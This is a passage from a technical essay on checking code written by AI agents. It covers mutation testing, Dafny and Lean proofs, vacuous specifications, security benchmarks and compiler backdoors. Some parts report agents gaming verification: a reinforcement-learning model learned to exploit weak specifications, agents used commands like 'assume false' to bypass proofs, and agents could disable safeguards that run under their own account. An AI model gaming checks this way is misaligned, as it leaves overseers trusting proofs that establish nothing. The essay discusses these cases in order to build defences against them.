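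These results suggest that a team should start with the verifier that detects the most faults, whoever makes it. A second model is worth adding if it catches faults that the first misses, which the team can measure by planting faults in its own software. The verifiers should not decide by vote, because a counterexample that the team can reproduce and that breaks the specification counts even if every other verifier missed it. Under this rule, an extra verifier can only increase the number of faults found, though it also uses more computing and produces more false oracles to sort out. If two models both find nothing, that is much weaker evidence of correctness than two independent inspections finding nothing.

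### Planting faults to test the tests

Mutation testing measures how many small faults a set of tests would detect. A tool first confirms that all the tests pass on the original program. It then makes a mutant, a copy with one small change, and runs the same tests on it. The mutant is killed if any test fails and survives otherwise. The tool repeats this for many mutants, and someone examines the survivors.

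Suppose a program must accept anyone whose age is at least 18, and its tests use the ages 17 and 30. A tool can change "at least 18" to "over 18", "at least 17" or "over 17":

| Program | Age 17 | Age 18 | Age 30 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: at least 18 | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts | |
| Mutant: over 18 | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts | Survives tests at 17 and 30, killed by a test at 18 |
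| Mutant: at least 17 | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Killed by the test at 17 |
| Mutant: over 17 | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts | Survives every test |

The mutant "over 18" survives until someone adds a test at 18, the boundary where mistakes are likely. No test can kill "over 17", because for whole-number ages it means the same as the original "at least 18". The mutation score leaves out such equivalent mutants because they don't help measure the quality of the tests, as *Large Language Models for Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2024) explains. If two of a tool's 40 mutants are equivalent and the tests kill 34, the score is 34/38, or 89%. Each of the four surviving non-equivalent mutants shows a fault that the tests would miss.

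Line coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during testing, is easier to measure but weaker evidence. The tests at 17 and 30 run every line of the age check and still miss the "over 18" error. A test that runs the whole function without checking the result also gives full coverage, but it can detect only a crash. Measuring coverage still helps to show where tests are missing, because tests cannot detect a wrong result from a line that never runs.

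A high mutation score does not show that the program is correct. Suppose the requirement is "at least 18", but the builder misreads it, writes "over 18", and adds a test that passes only if the program rejects an 18-year-old. The mutant "at least 18" is the correct program, but it fails this test and counts as killed. The score can still reach 100%, because it measures whether the tests fail when the code changes, including changes that would fix it. The expected answers therefore have to come from the specification.

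The mutants also have to resemble the faults that matter. A tool that replaces "at least" with "over" is unlikely to produce a fault like tying a retry key to the session instead of the user. In Sion and April's study, the builder's tests had a median mutation score of 95.2% but detected only 85.1% of the seeded faults. The other provider's verifier scored 96.6% on mutants but detected no more of the seeded faults than the builder's tests did. The mutation scores may also be too high, because Sion and April treated any mutant that survived the visible and hidden tests as probably equivalent to the original code.

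### Mutation testing at Meta

Researchers have studied mutation testing for more than five decades, but few companies have used it widely. Meta's *LLMs Are the Key to Mutation Testing and Better Compliance* (2025) attributes this to the number of mutants, the computing they require, unrealistic faults, equivalent mutants, and effort wasted on unimportant faults. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) still lists the computing required and the difficulty of fitting the method into developers' work as obstacles.

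Meta's tool ACH makes fewer mutants and targets them at a particular concern. An engineer uses ordinary language to describe a problem, such as a message reaching the wrong people, and a model writes a version of the code with that kind of fault. If the existing tests miss the fault, a model writes a test that passes on the original and fails on the faulty version. For the online shop, the description could be "a customer logs in again and is charged twice".

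*Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of running ACH in late 2024 on 10,795 classes (units of code) in Meta's Android software. ACH produced 9,095 mutants that compiled and passed the existing tests, and 571 new tests that caught previously undetected faults. Of these tests, 277 added no line coverage, so a team keeping only tests that increased coverage would have discarded almost half. An older Meta tool that aimed for coverage wrote tests for about six times the share of classes, but its tests caught only 2.4% of the mutants, compared with 15% for ACH.

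Engineers accepted 73% of the 191 tests they reviewed. Of the tests they rated for relevance to privacy, which ACH was meant to address, they considered only 36% relevant. Many engineers accepted tests for other reasons, such as covering an awkward case that nobody had tested. Acceptance also varied between teams, from 56% at WhatsApp to 90% at Messenger, so the rate partly reflects each team's habits.

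People examined a sample of 381 mutants and found that 36% were equivalent. Many of these only added a comment that claimed to introduce a bug. A model asked to find the equivalent mutants identified 47% of them, and 79% of those it flagged were equivalent. After Foster and colleagues added a step that removed the new comments and discarded identical copies, these figures rose to 96% and 95%. They rose because the added step handled easy cases, not because the model got better at comparing programs.

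ACH's tests guard against faults in later changes, but Meta has also used mutants to look for faults in a change a programmer has just submitted. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that infers the purpose of the change and lists ways it could go wrong. The system plants each possible mistake in the old code and writes a test that passes on the old code and fails on the mutant. It then runs the test on the new code. A failure may reveal a bug, or it may only mean that the programmer intended to change the behaviour.

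This method produced at least one such failure for 7.9% of the risky changes it examined, about twice the rate of a simpler method that treated the whole change as a mutant. Rules and model judges then filtered the failures, which cut human review work by about 70%. Over roughly six weeks, Becker and colleagues contacted engineers about 41 failures. Eight were real bugs, and four of those would have caused serious problems in production.

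About 80% of the alerts were therefore false alarms, far above the 5% that the XLA engineers consider fatal. Meta's engineers tolerated them because each alert was a short question about whether a change in behaviour was intended, and dismissing it took a few minutes instead of hours. The number of false alarms a team can accept depends on how quickly someone who knows what the change was meant to do can answer. A quick answer is harder to get when an agent made the change and nobody has read it.

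## Proving code correct for every input, and what the proof leaves out

Even tests that catch every planted fault run a program on only some of its possible inputs. A machine-checked proof covers every input that the precondition allows. The proof checker examines every step, so people do not need to read the proof or trust the agent that wrote it. They still need to know what the proof establishes, because an agent can prove a statement that requires almost nothing of the program.

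### One proof for every list

Suppose an agent must write a function that returns the largest number in a list. In Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, the finished work could look like this:

```
method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |nums| > 0
  ensures m in nums
  ensures forall j :: 0 <= j < |nums| ==> nums[j] <= m
{
  m := nums[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < |nums|
    invariant 1 <= i <= |nums|
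    invariant m in nums
    invariant forall j :: 0 <= j < i ==> nums[j] <= m
  {
    if nums[i] > m { m := nums[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line states the precondition that the list is not empty. The two `ensures` lines state the postcondition that the result `m` is in the list and that no number in the list is larger. A team can settle these lines before the agent starts. The agent writes the rest, including the `invariant` lines, which are part of the proof and have no effect when the program runs.

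An invariant is a statement that holds before a loop starts and after every pass through it. The last one here states that `m` is at least as large as each of the first `i` numbers. For the list [5,3,7], `m` is 5 after one number, still 5 after two, and 7 after three. Dafny does not run the program on this list or any other. It checks four points that apply to all lists:

1. Before the loop, `m` is the first number and `i` is 1, so the invariant holds. The precondition guarantees that a first number exists.
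2. If the invariant holds before a pass, it holds afterwards. Either the next number is no larger than `m`, or it becomes the new `m`.
3. The loop ends, because `i` grows by one each time and stops at the length of the list.
4. At that point the invariant covers the whole list, which gives the second line of the postcondition.

This is mathematical induction, and it lets a few lines cover infinitely many lists.

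Each line of the postcondition rules out different wrong programs. Without `m in nums`, a function could return one more than the largest number, and without the other line, it could return the first number in the list. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle et al., 2026) gives an even weaker postcondition for this task, which requires only that the result not be negative. A program that always returns 0 satisfies it, so Dafny accepts the proof, even though the correct result for [5,3,7] is 7.

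### How an agent gets a proof accepted

Agents usually find a proof by trial and correction. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical loop. The agent proposes a complete file, and a program checks that the original `requires` and `ensures` lines are still there and searches for commands that bypass the proof. One such command is `assume`, which makes Dafny accept a statement without proof. Everything after `assume false` verifies, because any conclusion follows from a contradiction.

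If the file passes these checks, Dafny tries to verify it. If verification fails, the agent receives a report of what failed and where, along with notes from its earlier attempts, and tries again, up to 20 times. Before the result is accepted, another model looks for subtler tricks, such as redefining a term in the specification so that it is always true.

Dafny can reject a correct program. If the agent leaves out the last invariant, `Max` still returns the right number for every list, but Dafny cannot prove the postcondition. A round of repair may therefore change only the proof. On a benchmark of 782 verified programs with such hints removed, the agent restored enough hints for 92.7% of the programs to verify again.

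Dafny uses a solver to check, for instance, whether any list could satisfy the invariant before a pass and break it afterwards. It accepts the program if the solver finds that no such list exists. Verus does the same for Rust. In Lean, the agent's work produces a complete proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. Anyone can rerun the kernel on the same proof.

### What agents can now prove

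In 2025, models' success at writing code and proving it correct depended heavily on the language. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) gave models formal specifications and asked for code with a proof. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The tasks differed between languages, but a gap remained on 157 tasks available in both Dafny and Verus. In Dafny, 87% of these were solved by at least one of nine models, compared with 47% in Verus.

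Those models did not have to write the specification. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriContest*, tested each part of the work separately and then all of it together, on 1,006 programming contest problems in Rust. GPT-5.5 had the best overall result of ten models, with one attempt at each task:

| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Write the program from a plain-language description | 97.5% |
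| Write the specification from the description | 57.2% |
| Prove a given program correct against a given specification | 13.8% |
| Do all three from the description | 6.8% |

If the three parts succeeded independently, GPT-5.5 would complete all of them 0.975 × 0.572 × 0.138 = 7.7% of the time, which is close to the measured rate.

The success rate from a single attempt understates how often an agent can find a proof when it uses the verifier's messages to repair its work. On 200 of the problems, GPT-5.5's proof rate rose from 14.5% after one round of repair to 48.5% after ten. Ten fresh attempts without feedback reached only 20.5%.

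Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, translated the benchmark's code and specifications into 1,325 Lean theorems. Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, proved them all five months after the benchmark appeared. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. Lean accepted 71% of the proofs at the first official check, and none needed more than seven checks.

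A proof counted only if the agent had left the theorem unchanged, byte for byte, and if the proof passed again in a clean copy of the project. It could use no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. (An axiom is a statement that a proof may use without proving it.)

Smaller models are catching up with larger ones. On a sample of ten theorems, Claude Haiku 4.5 proved none, while Haiku 5.5 proved all ten at every effort setting except the lowest. Serbanuta and colleagues cut the recorded cost of running the whole benchmark from $1,792 to $643 by using the cheap model GPT-6 Luna first and Opus 5.5 only where Luna failed.

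These results are not directly comparable with the 13.8%, because the agents had tools, worked examples and repeated feedback. Serbanuta and colleagues therefore also ran Opus 5.5 in Verus, with up to ten attempts, on the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs. It proved 49, 18 of them at the first attempt. The model may have seen those reference proofs, which had been public since May. No earlier Lean proofs of the theorems existed, but a remembered invariant could still have helped. The last row of the table also remains untested for Opus 5.5, because the model was given the specifications and did not have to write them.

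Another prover did less well on similar material. Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, built a system in which an agent can delegate parts of a proof to other agents, sometimes more than 300. Running on Anthropic's Fable 5, it proved or refuted the statement in each of the 189 tasks in the VERINA benchmark. It then attempted 2,000 new statements about Rust programs translated into Lean and proved 52.7% within 30 minutes each.

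The time limit alone probably doesn't explain the difference, since nine in ten of Opus 5.5's proofs took under nine minutes. VeriContest's theorems all came from programs already proved correct. A model wrote Ganguly and colleagues' statements and made some of them false on purpose, so even a perfect prover might score below 100%.

Contest problems are also small and self-contained. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) instead used 500 real issues from Python projects. Claude Opus 4.8's changes passed the hidden tests on 85.0% of the issues. But only 58.2% passed the tests and also matched the known correct fix on every input tried by a model that was searching for differences. When the agent received a correct formal specification and a verifier, 95.1% of its changes passed the tests, and 94.2% passed both the tests and verification. Specifications that the agent wrote itself brought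 no improvement, mostly because they left out part of the required behaviour.

### Proofs that establish very little

An acceptance rate means little unless we know what the verifier checked. Vempaty and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 follow an earlier published method, in which a model writes a Dafny program that a tool then converts to Python. Dafny accepted 99.1% of 1,640 programs for the HumanEval problems. Of the accepted programs, 94.7% had no postcondition, 3.4% had one that didn't refer to a rule defined in the specification, and only 1.9% had one that did.

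Dafny had still proved some properties of the programs without a postcondition, for example that they finish, but not that they return the right answer. The method's prompt includes a sample task with no postcondition, followed by examples that Dafny checks only when the program runs, and the model probably copied this pattern. Vempaty and colleagues blame the use of acceptance as a measure, not the method.

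They also caution that a missing reference does not prove that a postcondition is empty. The `Max` function above would fail their check because it states its rules directly instead of naming a rule from a separate specification, while a rule called `MaxCorrect` that is always true would pass. The check takes less than ten milliseconds and can find programs that need a closer look, but it cannot determine what a rule means.

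Their own system accepts only programs that pass this check. On two sets of Rust tasks, 11.5% and 14.8% of its fully verified programs still failed hidden tests. The specification may have missed part of the requirement, but a fault in the translation to Rust or in the tests would cause the same failures. On the second set, 1,316 programs were verified and passed the tests, but only 535 of them (41%) also passed VeriContest's checks on their specifications. Many of the others were apparently correct programs that the agent had proved against a faulty specification.

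*When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* argues that a proof "cannot be gamed" because it covers all inputs, but an agent can still game the specification. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) rewarded a model whenever the Dafny verifier accepted its program. The average reward for verified programs rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the model had learned to exploit weak specifications instead of solving the tasks. After Tan removed the vulnerable tasks and let the model respond to the verifier's messages, the share of accepted programs rose from 9.7% to 31.1%.

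### lean-zip under attack

The lean-zip compression library, which an agent converted from zlib to Lean, has a more demanding specification. Its main theorem is that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original, at every compression level, for data under a gigabyte. The size limit comes from how the agent built the proof, not from compression itself. In a later version, shown in a talk on Lean's website, the caller chooses the limit.

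The theorem covers only data that the library's own compressor produced. It does not cover what the decompressor does with a file that is damaged or crafted by an attacker. It also does not guarantee that other programs can read the compressed data, that the data is smaller than the original, or that the library runs in reasonable time and memory. The tests that came with zlib cover some of these gaps.

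*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break the library. The author removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not learn that the code was verified and give up early. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, executing the code 105,823,818 times. It found no memory errors in the library's own code, but it found two faults that the proofs did not cover.

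One bug was in the ZIP archive parser, for which nobody had written any theorems. A ZIP file records the size of its compressed contents, and the parser requested that much memory without checking it against the file's size. A 156-byte file with a recorded size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash.

The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store *n* bytes, the runtime requests 24 + *n* bytes of memory. The largest number it can use for this sum is 2⁶⁴ − 1, and anything larger wraps round, starting again at 0. If the size stated in a file is 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the sum becomes 23. The runtime then reserves about 23 bytes and may write far more than that. This fault affected every version of Lean 4 up to that point.

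Csmith's tests of CompCert had shown the same pattern in 2011, with bugs in the unverified front end and none in the verified optimisation passes. The 105 million runs are strong evidence that lean-zip's verified code is memory-safe, though that safety is partly due to Lean's type system, which rules out many memory errors in any program. Users still depend on the theorem for assurance that the output is correct, which fuzzing rarely checks.

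### What a proof asks people to trust

Lean's runtime is part of lean-zip's trusted base, which is everything that must be right for a check's verdict to be meaningful. For a program that agents translate into Lean and prove correct, the trusted base includes at least these parts:

| Part | What a fault can do | How to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Allow a wrong program | Test it on right and wrong outputs |
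| Axioms | Make a false statement provable | List the axioms each proof uses |
| Kernel | Accept an invalid proof | Check the proof with independently written kernels |
| Translation into Lean | Make the proof apply to a different program | Run both versions on the same inputs |
| Compiler and runtime | Make the running program differ from the proved one | Test and fuzz the compiled program |

In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits found a fault that shows why these parts need separate checks. Its *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes how Lean appeared to accept a few lines as a proof of a theorem that mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove. The fault was in a function that extracts part of a string. According to its logical definition, the function should return an empty string when asked for one byte at an extremely distant position,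 but the compiled version returned the entire original string.

Lean can evaluate an expression from its logical definition. It also has a faster command, `native_decide`, which compiles the expression, runs it and adds the result as an axiom. Trail of Bits used both methods on the same text. One result was empty and the other was not, so it was possible to prove in Lean that an empty string equals a non-empty one. Any statement can be proved from that contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

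The kernel correctly confirmed that the conclusion followed from the axioms, but one of the axioms was false. Lean's `#print axioms` command lists every axiom that a theorem depends on. For the false proof, it printed the three standard axioms and a fourth from `native_decide`. Serbanuta and colleagues' acceptance check would have rejected the proof because of the fourth axiom. Lean's developers fixed the memory problem in the compiled function within about three hours of the report, and the remaining mismatch within five days.

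Listing the axioms a proof uses shows what the theorem assumes, but not whether the compiled program matches the definitions in the proof. Suppose an agent proves a text-processing program correct using only the standard axioms. The proof relies on the logical definition of a string function, but users run the compiled version, which could still have behaved differently at extreme string positions.

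Independent kernels guard against a different fault, a bug in the kernel. Programmers have written several for Lean, including nanoda in Rust and lean4lean in Lean. A disagreement between them exposes a bug, as in differential testing. These kernels would not have caught the string fault if their users had allowed the fourth axiom, because the proof followed correctly from it. They also cannot check whether the theorem describes what anybody wanted.

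Solvers make the trusted base much larger. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, points out that anyone can test a counterexample that a solver finds, but there is nothing to inspect when the solver reports that none exists. Verus depends on such reports from the solver z3, which has had dozens of bugs that could make it report a false result. Philipp found cases where five solvers, including z3, wrongly reported that no counterexample existed, and found similar faults in three proof checkers.

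The remedy is to have the solver produce a certificate that a simpler program can check. Philipp had AI agents write such checkers and prove them correct. Most kinds of certificate have two checkers, verified with different tools. The checkers certified all 3,726 answers that Verus had needed from z3 to verify 20 Rust packages, including the checkers' own code.

Even a verified checker can report its result wrongly. In an early version of one such checker, the proof covered the decision but not the code that printed it. Philipp deliberately swapped the program's two endings, and the altered checker still passed verification. It then printed "verified" for every certificate it had rejected. The proof now also covers which ending the program runs, and each component has a manifest listing what people still have to trust.

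### Whether proof can replace review

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it, and he expects proof to make it unnecessary for people to read AI-generated code. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, argues in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* for rebuilding widely used software with proofs, starting with components such as cryptography and compression. He notes that an attacker who has studied a test suite can plant a fault that the tests miss, whereas a specification defines correct behaviour independently of whoever wrote the code.

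Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* adds that attackers now have AI too. Mozilla used AI models to find and fix 423 security bugs in Firefox in a month, but an attacker with the same models needs only one bug the defenders missed. Galois builds verification tools, so it has an interest in concluding that patching is not enough, but it admits in the article that proof has been too expensive and the tools too fragmented for wide use.

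Proving code correct used to be too expensive for most software because, Kleppmann writes, the bugs cost less than the proofs that would prevent them. He gives the example of seL4, an operating system kernel with 8,700 lines of C. Proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or half a working day and 23 lines of proof for each line of code.

VeriContest's programs average 37 lines, so Opus 5.5's proofs cost about five cents per line of code. An operating system kernel is much harder to verify than a contest program, but the difference in cost is so large that the old cost estimates no longer apply to small, well-specified code.

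Writing the specification still takes a lot of work. Tan cites a project in which expert mathematicians needed a month just to state one theorem in Lean. Kleppmann accepts that writing specifications still takes expertise, though he considers it far easier than writing proofs. Serbanuta and colleagues do not yet know how well their results carry over to their customers' software, where somebody has to write each specification from scratch.

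De Moura answers the objection that real systems have many parts by arguing that verified parts fit together better than tested ones. If an auction program uses `Max` to find the highest bid, Dafny rejects the program until it handles an auction with no bids, because `Max` requires a non-empty list. Separate tests of the two parts could easily miss that case. But if the auction program is unverified Python, nothing stops it from passing an empty list, which the proof of `Max` does not cover. The unchecked size in lean-zip's archive parser caused trouble at a similar boundary between verified and unverified code.

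Agents also struggle to prove all the parts of a system together. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to write and prove the code for 43 projects with 2,705 specifications in total. The best configuration, GPT-5.5 at a high effort setting, proved 87.3% of the specifications but finished only 27 projects in the 90 minutes allowed for each. In the other 16, many specifications depended on the same few invariants, which the agent had not found.

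Ye and colleagues tested no model newer than GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5. The newest models may do much better, as they did on VeriContest, but we can't conclude that from proofs of many small programs. The tools also have to handle larger programs. According to the talk on Lean's website, the standard way of generating proof obligations slowed down disproportionately as programs grew. A new method avoided this on a test program with up to 1,000 repeated steps.

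A proof leaves out any requirement that nobody wrote into the specification. Breen and colleagues' agent verified 127 solutions to easy and medium contest problems, but only 38 passed the contests' own tests. The other 89 ran out of time or memory, and none gave a wrong answer. The specifications did not limit time or memory, so the agent could choose slow algorithms that were easy to prove correct. Ye and colleagues saw agents make the same choice. A team can specify limits on running time, and de Moura wants tools that can also prove the absence of timing leaks, but somebody has to think of each requirement first.

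Other requirements cannot be written as a postcondition. Ma and colleagues tried to build verified versions of 266 larger Python tasks and failed on 22 with every tool they used. Most of the 22 only renamed or moved code, which does not change a function's output. No formula can express whether an app explains a declined card clearly, and a proof cannot establish that the phone app will keep sending the same order number when it retries. De Moura accepts that choosing what counts as correct depends partly on values, but argues that a written specification at least makes the choice visible.

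Philipp's project comes closest to replacing review with proof. No person reads the code or the proofs, but a human reviews the specifications, which the implementing agents are not allowed to change. In an attack on the project's own safeguards, the verified checkers stopped every planted fault, but the tools that enforce the rules let faults through in six places. Philipp fixed these gaps and repeated the measurements. The tools still run under the same account as the agents, so an agent that tried to disable them might succeed.

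In the online shop, the code that recognises repeated order numbers is a good candidate for proof. A short rule describes what it must do, mistakes cost money, and the dangerous cases are sequences of events that tests may never try. Requests that arrive at the same moment make the proof harder, and Vero includes few programs of this kind. But Veil, a verifier built on Lean, has proved that a protocol for reaching agreement works for any number of computers. A proof for the shop would have to assume that the database keeps every number it records and that the bank makes one charge per request. Someone who knows the database and the bank would have to check both.

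## Finding what tests of behaviour miss: security, hidden functions and upkeep

An online shop's software can be proved to make exactly one charge for every order number and still let a stranger read other customers' orders. It can also contain a branch that refunds the wrong account when it receives one particular number, or be so tangled that nobody can change it a year later. Someone reading the code carefully might notice these problems, but tests that compare outputs with expected answers mostly miss them. A team that has stopped reading its code therefore needs other checks.

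### Requirements that forbid something

A security requirement usually means that no input may ever cause a particular outcome, and the inputs that matter are the ones an attacker would choose. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that built an operating system command from a user's text, so a user could insert their own command. An agent's repair limited the length of the text and renamed some variables, but the program still ran whatever the text contained. The repair passed its tests because they used only harmless text. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, so the case illustrates the problem but is weak evidence about current agents.

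A team can make such a requirement executable by stating what a successful attack would do and checking whether it happens. For a function that unpacks archives, a property test can generate archives with unusual file names and check that every unpacked file lands inside the chosen folder. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, wrote such tests for 150 real vulnerabilities. They accepted a security test only if it failed on the vulnerable program and passed on the repaired one. They also ran each test on the vulnerable program with the repair pasted in as comments, which exposes tests that only search the code for certain words.

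### Why secrecy takes two runs

Suppose customers log in with a six-digit code. The program compares a guess with the stored code digit by digit and stops at the first difference. Here is what happens when somebody guesses 470000:

| Stored code | Reply | Digits compared |
|---|---|---|
| 471925 | Wrong code | 3 |
| 129630 | Wrong code | 1 |

Both replies are right. A safe program that always took as long as three comparisons would produce the first row, and one that always took as long as one comparison would produce the second, so any check that rejected either run on its own would also reject a safe program. The leak shows only when we compare the runs, because the guess is the same but the time changes with the secret. An attacker who can measure the time can work out the code one digit at a time, in at most 60 guesses instead of up to a million.

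Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, credits Clarkson and Schneider with the general term for such requirements. In 2008 they gave the name hyperproperties to properties that relate several runs of a system. For the login, with guess *g* and stored codes *s* and *s*′, the requirement is

observed(*g*, *s*) = observed(*g*, *s*′) whenever *s* ≠ *g* and *s*′ ≠ *g*

where "observed" covers both the reply and the time it takes. The condition at the end allows the login to reveal whether the guess was right. Without it the rule would be too strong, and no working login could satisfy it.

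A test can run two copies of the program with the same guess and different codes, much as metamorphic testing compares two restaurant bills. Measured times vary, so the test has to repeat each run many times or count the steps the program executes. It also needs pairs of codes that make the program do different amounts of work. If the codes are random, both differ from the guess in the first digit 81% of the time, and the program does the same work for both. Twenty random pairs would almost certainly expose this leak, but they would probably miss one that depends on a rare pattern in a long key.

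In *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, de Moura imagines an agent rewriting a library that encrypts web traffic. The new version passes every test, but one of its branches depends on bits of the secret key, so its timing can leak them. He calls the leak invisible to testing, which is true of tests that check one output at a time. A proof that the timing never depends on the key would cover every pair of keys, provided its model of timing matches the processor.

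### How often agents write vulnerable code

Wu and colleagues turned their 150 vulnerabilities into 450 tasks by asking agents to rewrite the affected function, the whole file or a larger part of the project. The instructions described what the code should do and never mentioned security. Six agents passed the functional tests on 74% to 91% of the tasks, but the best of them, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that was both working and secure on only 25%. Results depended heavily on the kind of weakness:

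| Weakness | What the code has to do | Working and secure, all six agents |
|---|---|---|
| Memory errors | Check sizes and limits | 34% |
| Unsafe file paths | Stay inside the permitted folder | 24% |
| Missing access control | Check who is asking | 18% |
| Requests to forbidden addresses | Refuse to contact certain computers | 2% |
| Exposed information | Leave private data out of replies | 1% |

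A competent programmer checks sizes without being asked, but nobody can tell from a functional specification which data a reply may contain, so somebody has to write that down. When Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for secure code, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate rose from 25% to 46%, but the last two rows of the table barely improved.

These percentages do not describe ordinary code, because every task came from a place where an earlier programmer had made a mistake, and the selection favoured hard cases. The same limit applies to SecureVibeBench, another benchmark based on real vulnerabilities. Its best agent wrote correct and secure code on 23.8% of tasks, according to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026). For code in actual use, *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, 2026) cites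 a 2025 study of snippets that Copilot and similar tools had written in GitHub projects. The study found security weaknesses in 29.5% of the Python snippets, though those tools were older.

Agents also copy vulnerabilities that are already in a project. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, prepared 20 pairs of tasks in real C and C++ projects. The two tasks in each pair were identical, except that similar code elsewhere in the project was less secure for one task. Agents wrote secure code 35 percentage points less often when that similar code was less secure. In a separate experiment with web applications, insecure neighbouring programs lowered the rate of secure code by only about three points compared with no neighbouring programs.

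When asked to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the flaw 70% of the time, so they could often recognise a mistake they had not looked for while writing. A separate security review is therefore worthwhile even when the same model does it. Repairing an old vulnerability also removes a bad example that agents might follow.

### AI reviewers as security checks

*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 265 real changes that had each introduced a vulnerability into a project such as Firefox or OpenSSL. A model got credit only if it explained the cause. The best, Grok 4.6, found 78% of the flaws, and the weakest found 33%. In 68% of the misses, the model reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but gave the wrong explanation. An agent that acted on such a report could fix something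 else and leave the vulnerability in place.

All eight models missed the same 23 flaws. If their misses had been independent, there would probably have been no flaw that all eight missed. The study did not measure how many of the models' other findings were false alarms.

A team can run a similar test on old versions of its own code, because a confirmed vulnerability is present just before its repair and gone just after. At Airbnb, Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri found that GPT-5.5 caught 57% of 40 vulnerabilities when it reviewed the changes that had introduced them, and Sonnet 4.6 caught 69% of 49 when it searched the whole repository. With so few cases, the first figure could be off by 15 points either way. It may also be too high, because they had used the reviewer's failures to improve its instructions.

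False alarms are a serious problem for some reviewers. *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026) reports that open models often flagged harmless code as vulnerable. A report is much easier to judge if it includes an input that triggers the flaw. In autumn 2026, pancake, the maintainer of the program-analysis tool radare2, received 372 such reports from Anthropic's scanner. The maintainer tested them and spotted no false positives, even though the code had already been through years of fuzzing and other analysis (*Myths in R2Land*, 2026).

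Repairs have not kept pace with the reports. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) cites a researcher's count of 217 repaired vulnerabilities after seven months of Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which had reported thousands. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a GitHub and Microsoft pilot in which checking reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 reports for six projects. Agents can write repairs quickly, but each repair is another unread change that has to pass all the other checks.

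### Behaviour that a rare input sets off

Suppose a branch in the shop's refund code runs only when a 32-bit number in the request has one particular value. Somebody may have planted it, or an agent may have added it for debugging and left it there. A random test has a 1 in 2³² chance of reaching the branch, or about 1 in 4.3 billion. The chance that at least one of *n* tests reaches it is

1 − (1 − 2⁻³²)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−n/2³²)

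A billion tests have about a 21% chance of hitting the 32-bit value and about a 1 in 18 billion chance of hitting a 64-bit one. At a million tests a second, a tester would need about 50 minutes for an even chance of hitting the 32-bit value, and about 400,000 years for the 64-bit one.

A reader can find the comparison with that number in the code without luck, and so can static analysis, which examines code without running it. A tool can list comparisons with unexplained numbers and trace the routes by which customer data could reach the network. Coverage measurements show which branches no test has entered, and symbolic execution can often calculate the input that would reach them. A theorem published by Henry Rice in 1953 implies that no program can correctly decide, for all programs, whether they ever show a given behaviour. Every static analyser therefore misses some cases, raises false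 alarms or sometimes gives no answer.

Trying to prove that refunds go to the right account would expose a branch of the code that broke that rule, but not a branch that refunded the right account and also sent the customer's address to another computer.

### Whether the checked code is the code that runs

Analysing source code is useful only if the running program matches it. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described a compiler altered to add a backdoor to the login program whenever it compiled that program. A second alteration made the compiler insert both alterations into every new copy of itself. Thompson could then delete them from the compiler's source code. People could read the source code of both programs without finding anything wrong, but the compiled login program would still let him in.

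The argument applies to static analysis and many proofs as well as to human readers, since all of them examine the source. Part of the remedy is a reproducible build, in which the same source and tools always produce the same file, byte for byte. Several people can then build the program on separate machines and compare the results. If the files match, nobody has altered the program on just one of those machines.

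All the files would also match if everyone used Thompson's compiler. David A. Wheeler's answer, diverse double-compiling, uses a second, unrelated compiler to compile the suspect compiler's source, then uses the result to compile that source again. With reproducible builds, an untampered compiler built from that source will be identical to the final file, so any difference needs an explanation. A match shows only that the compiled file corresponds to its source. A function hidden in the source itself would pass all these comparisons, so static analysis is still needed to find it.

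### Giving the program less access

A hidden function can do only what the surrounding system permits. A team can therefore divide the shop into parts, give each part only the access it needs, and have the operating system and database enforce those limits:

| Part | What it may access | What its code could still do wrong |
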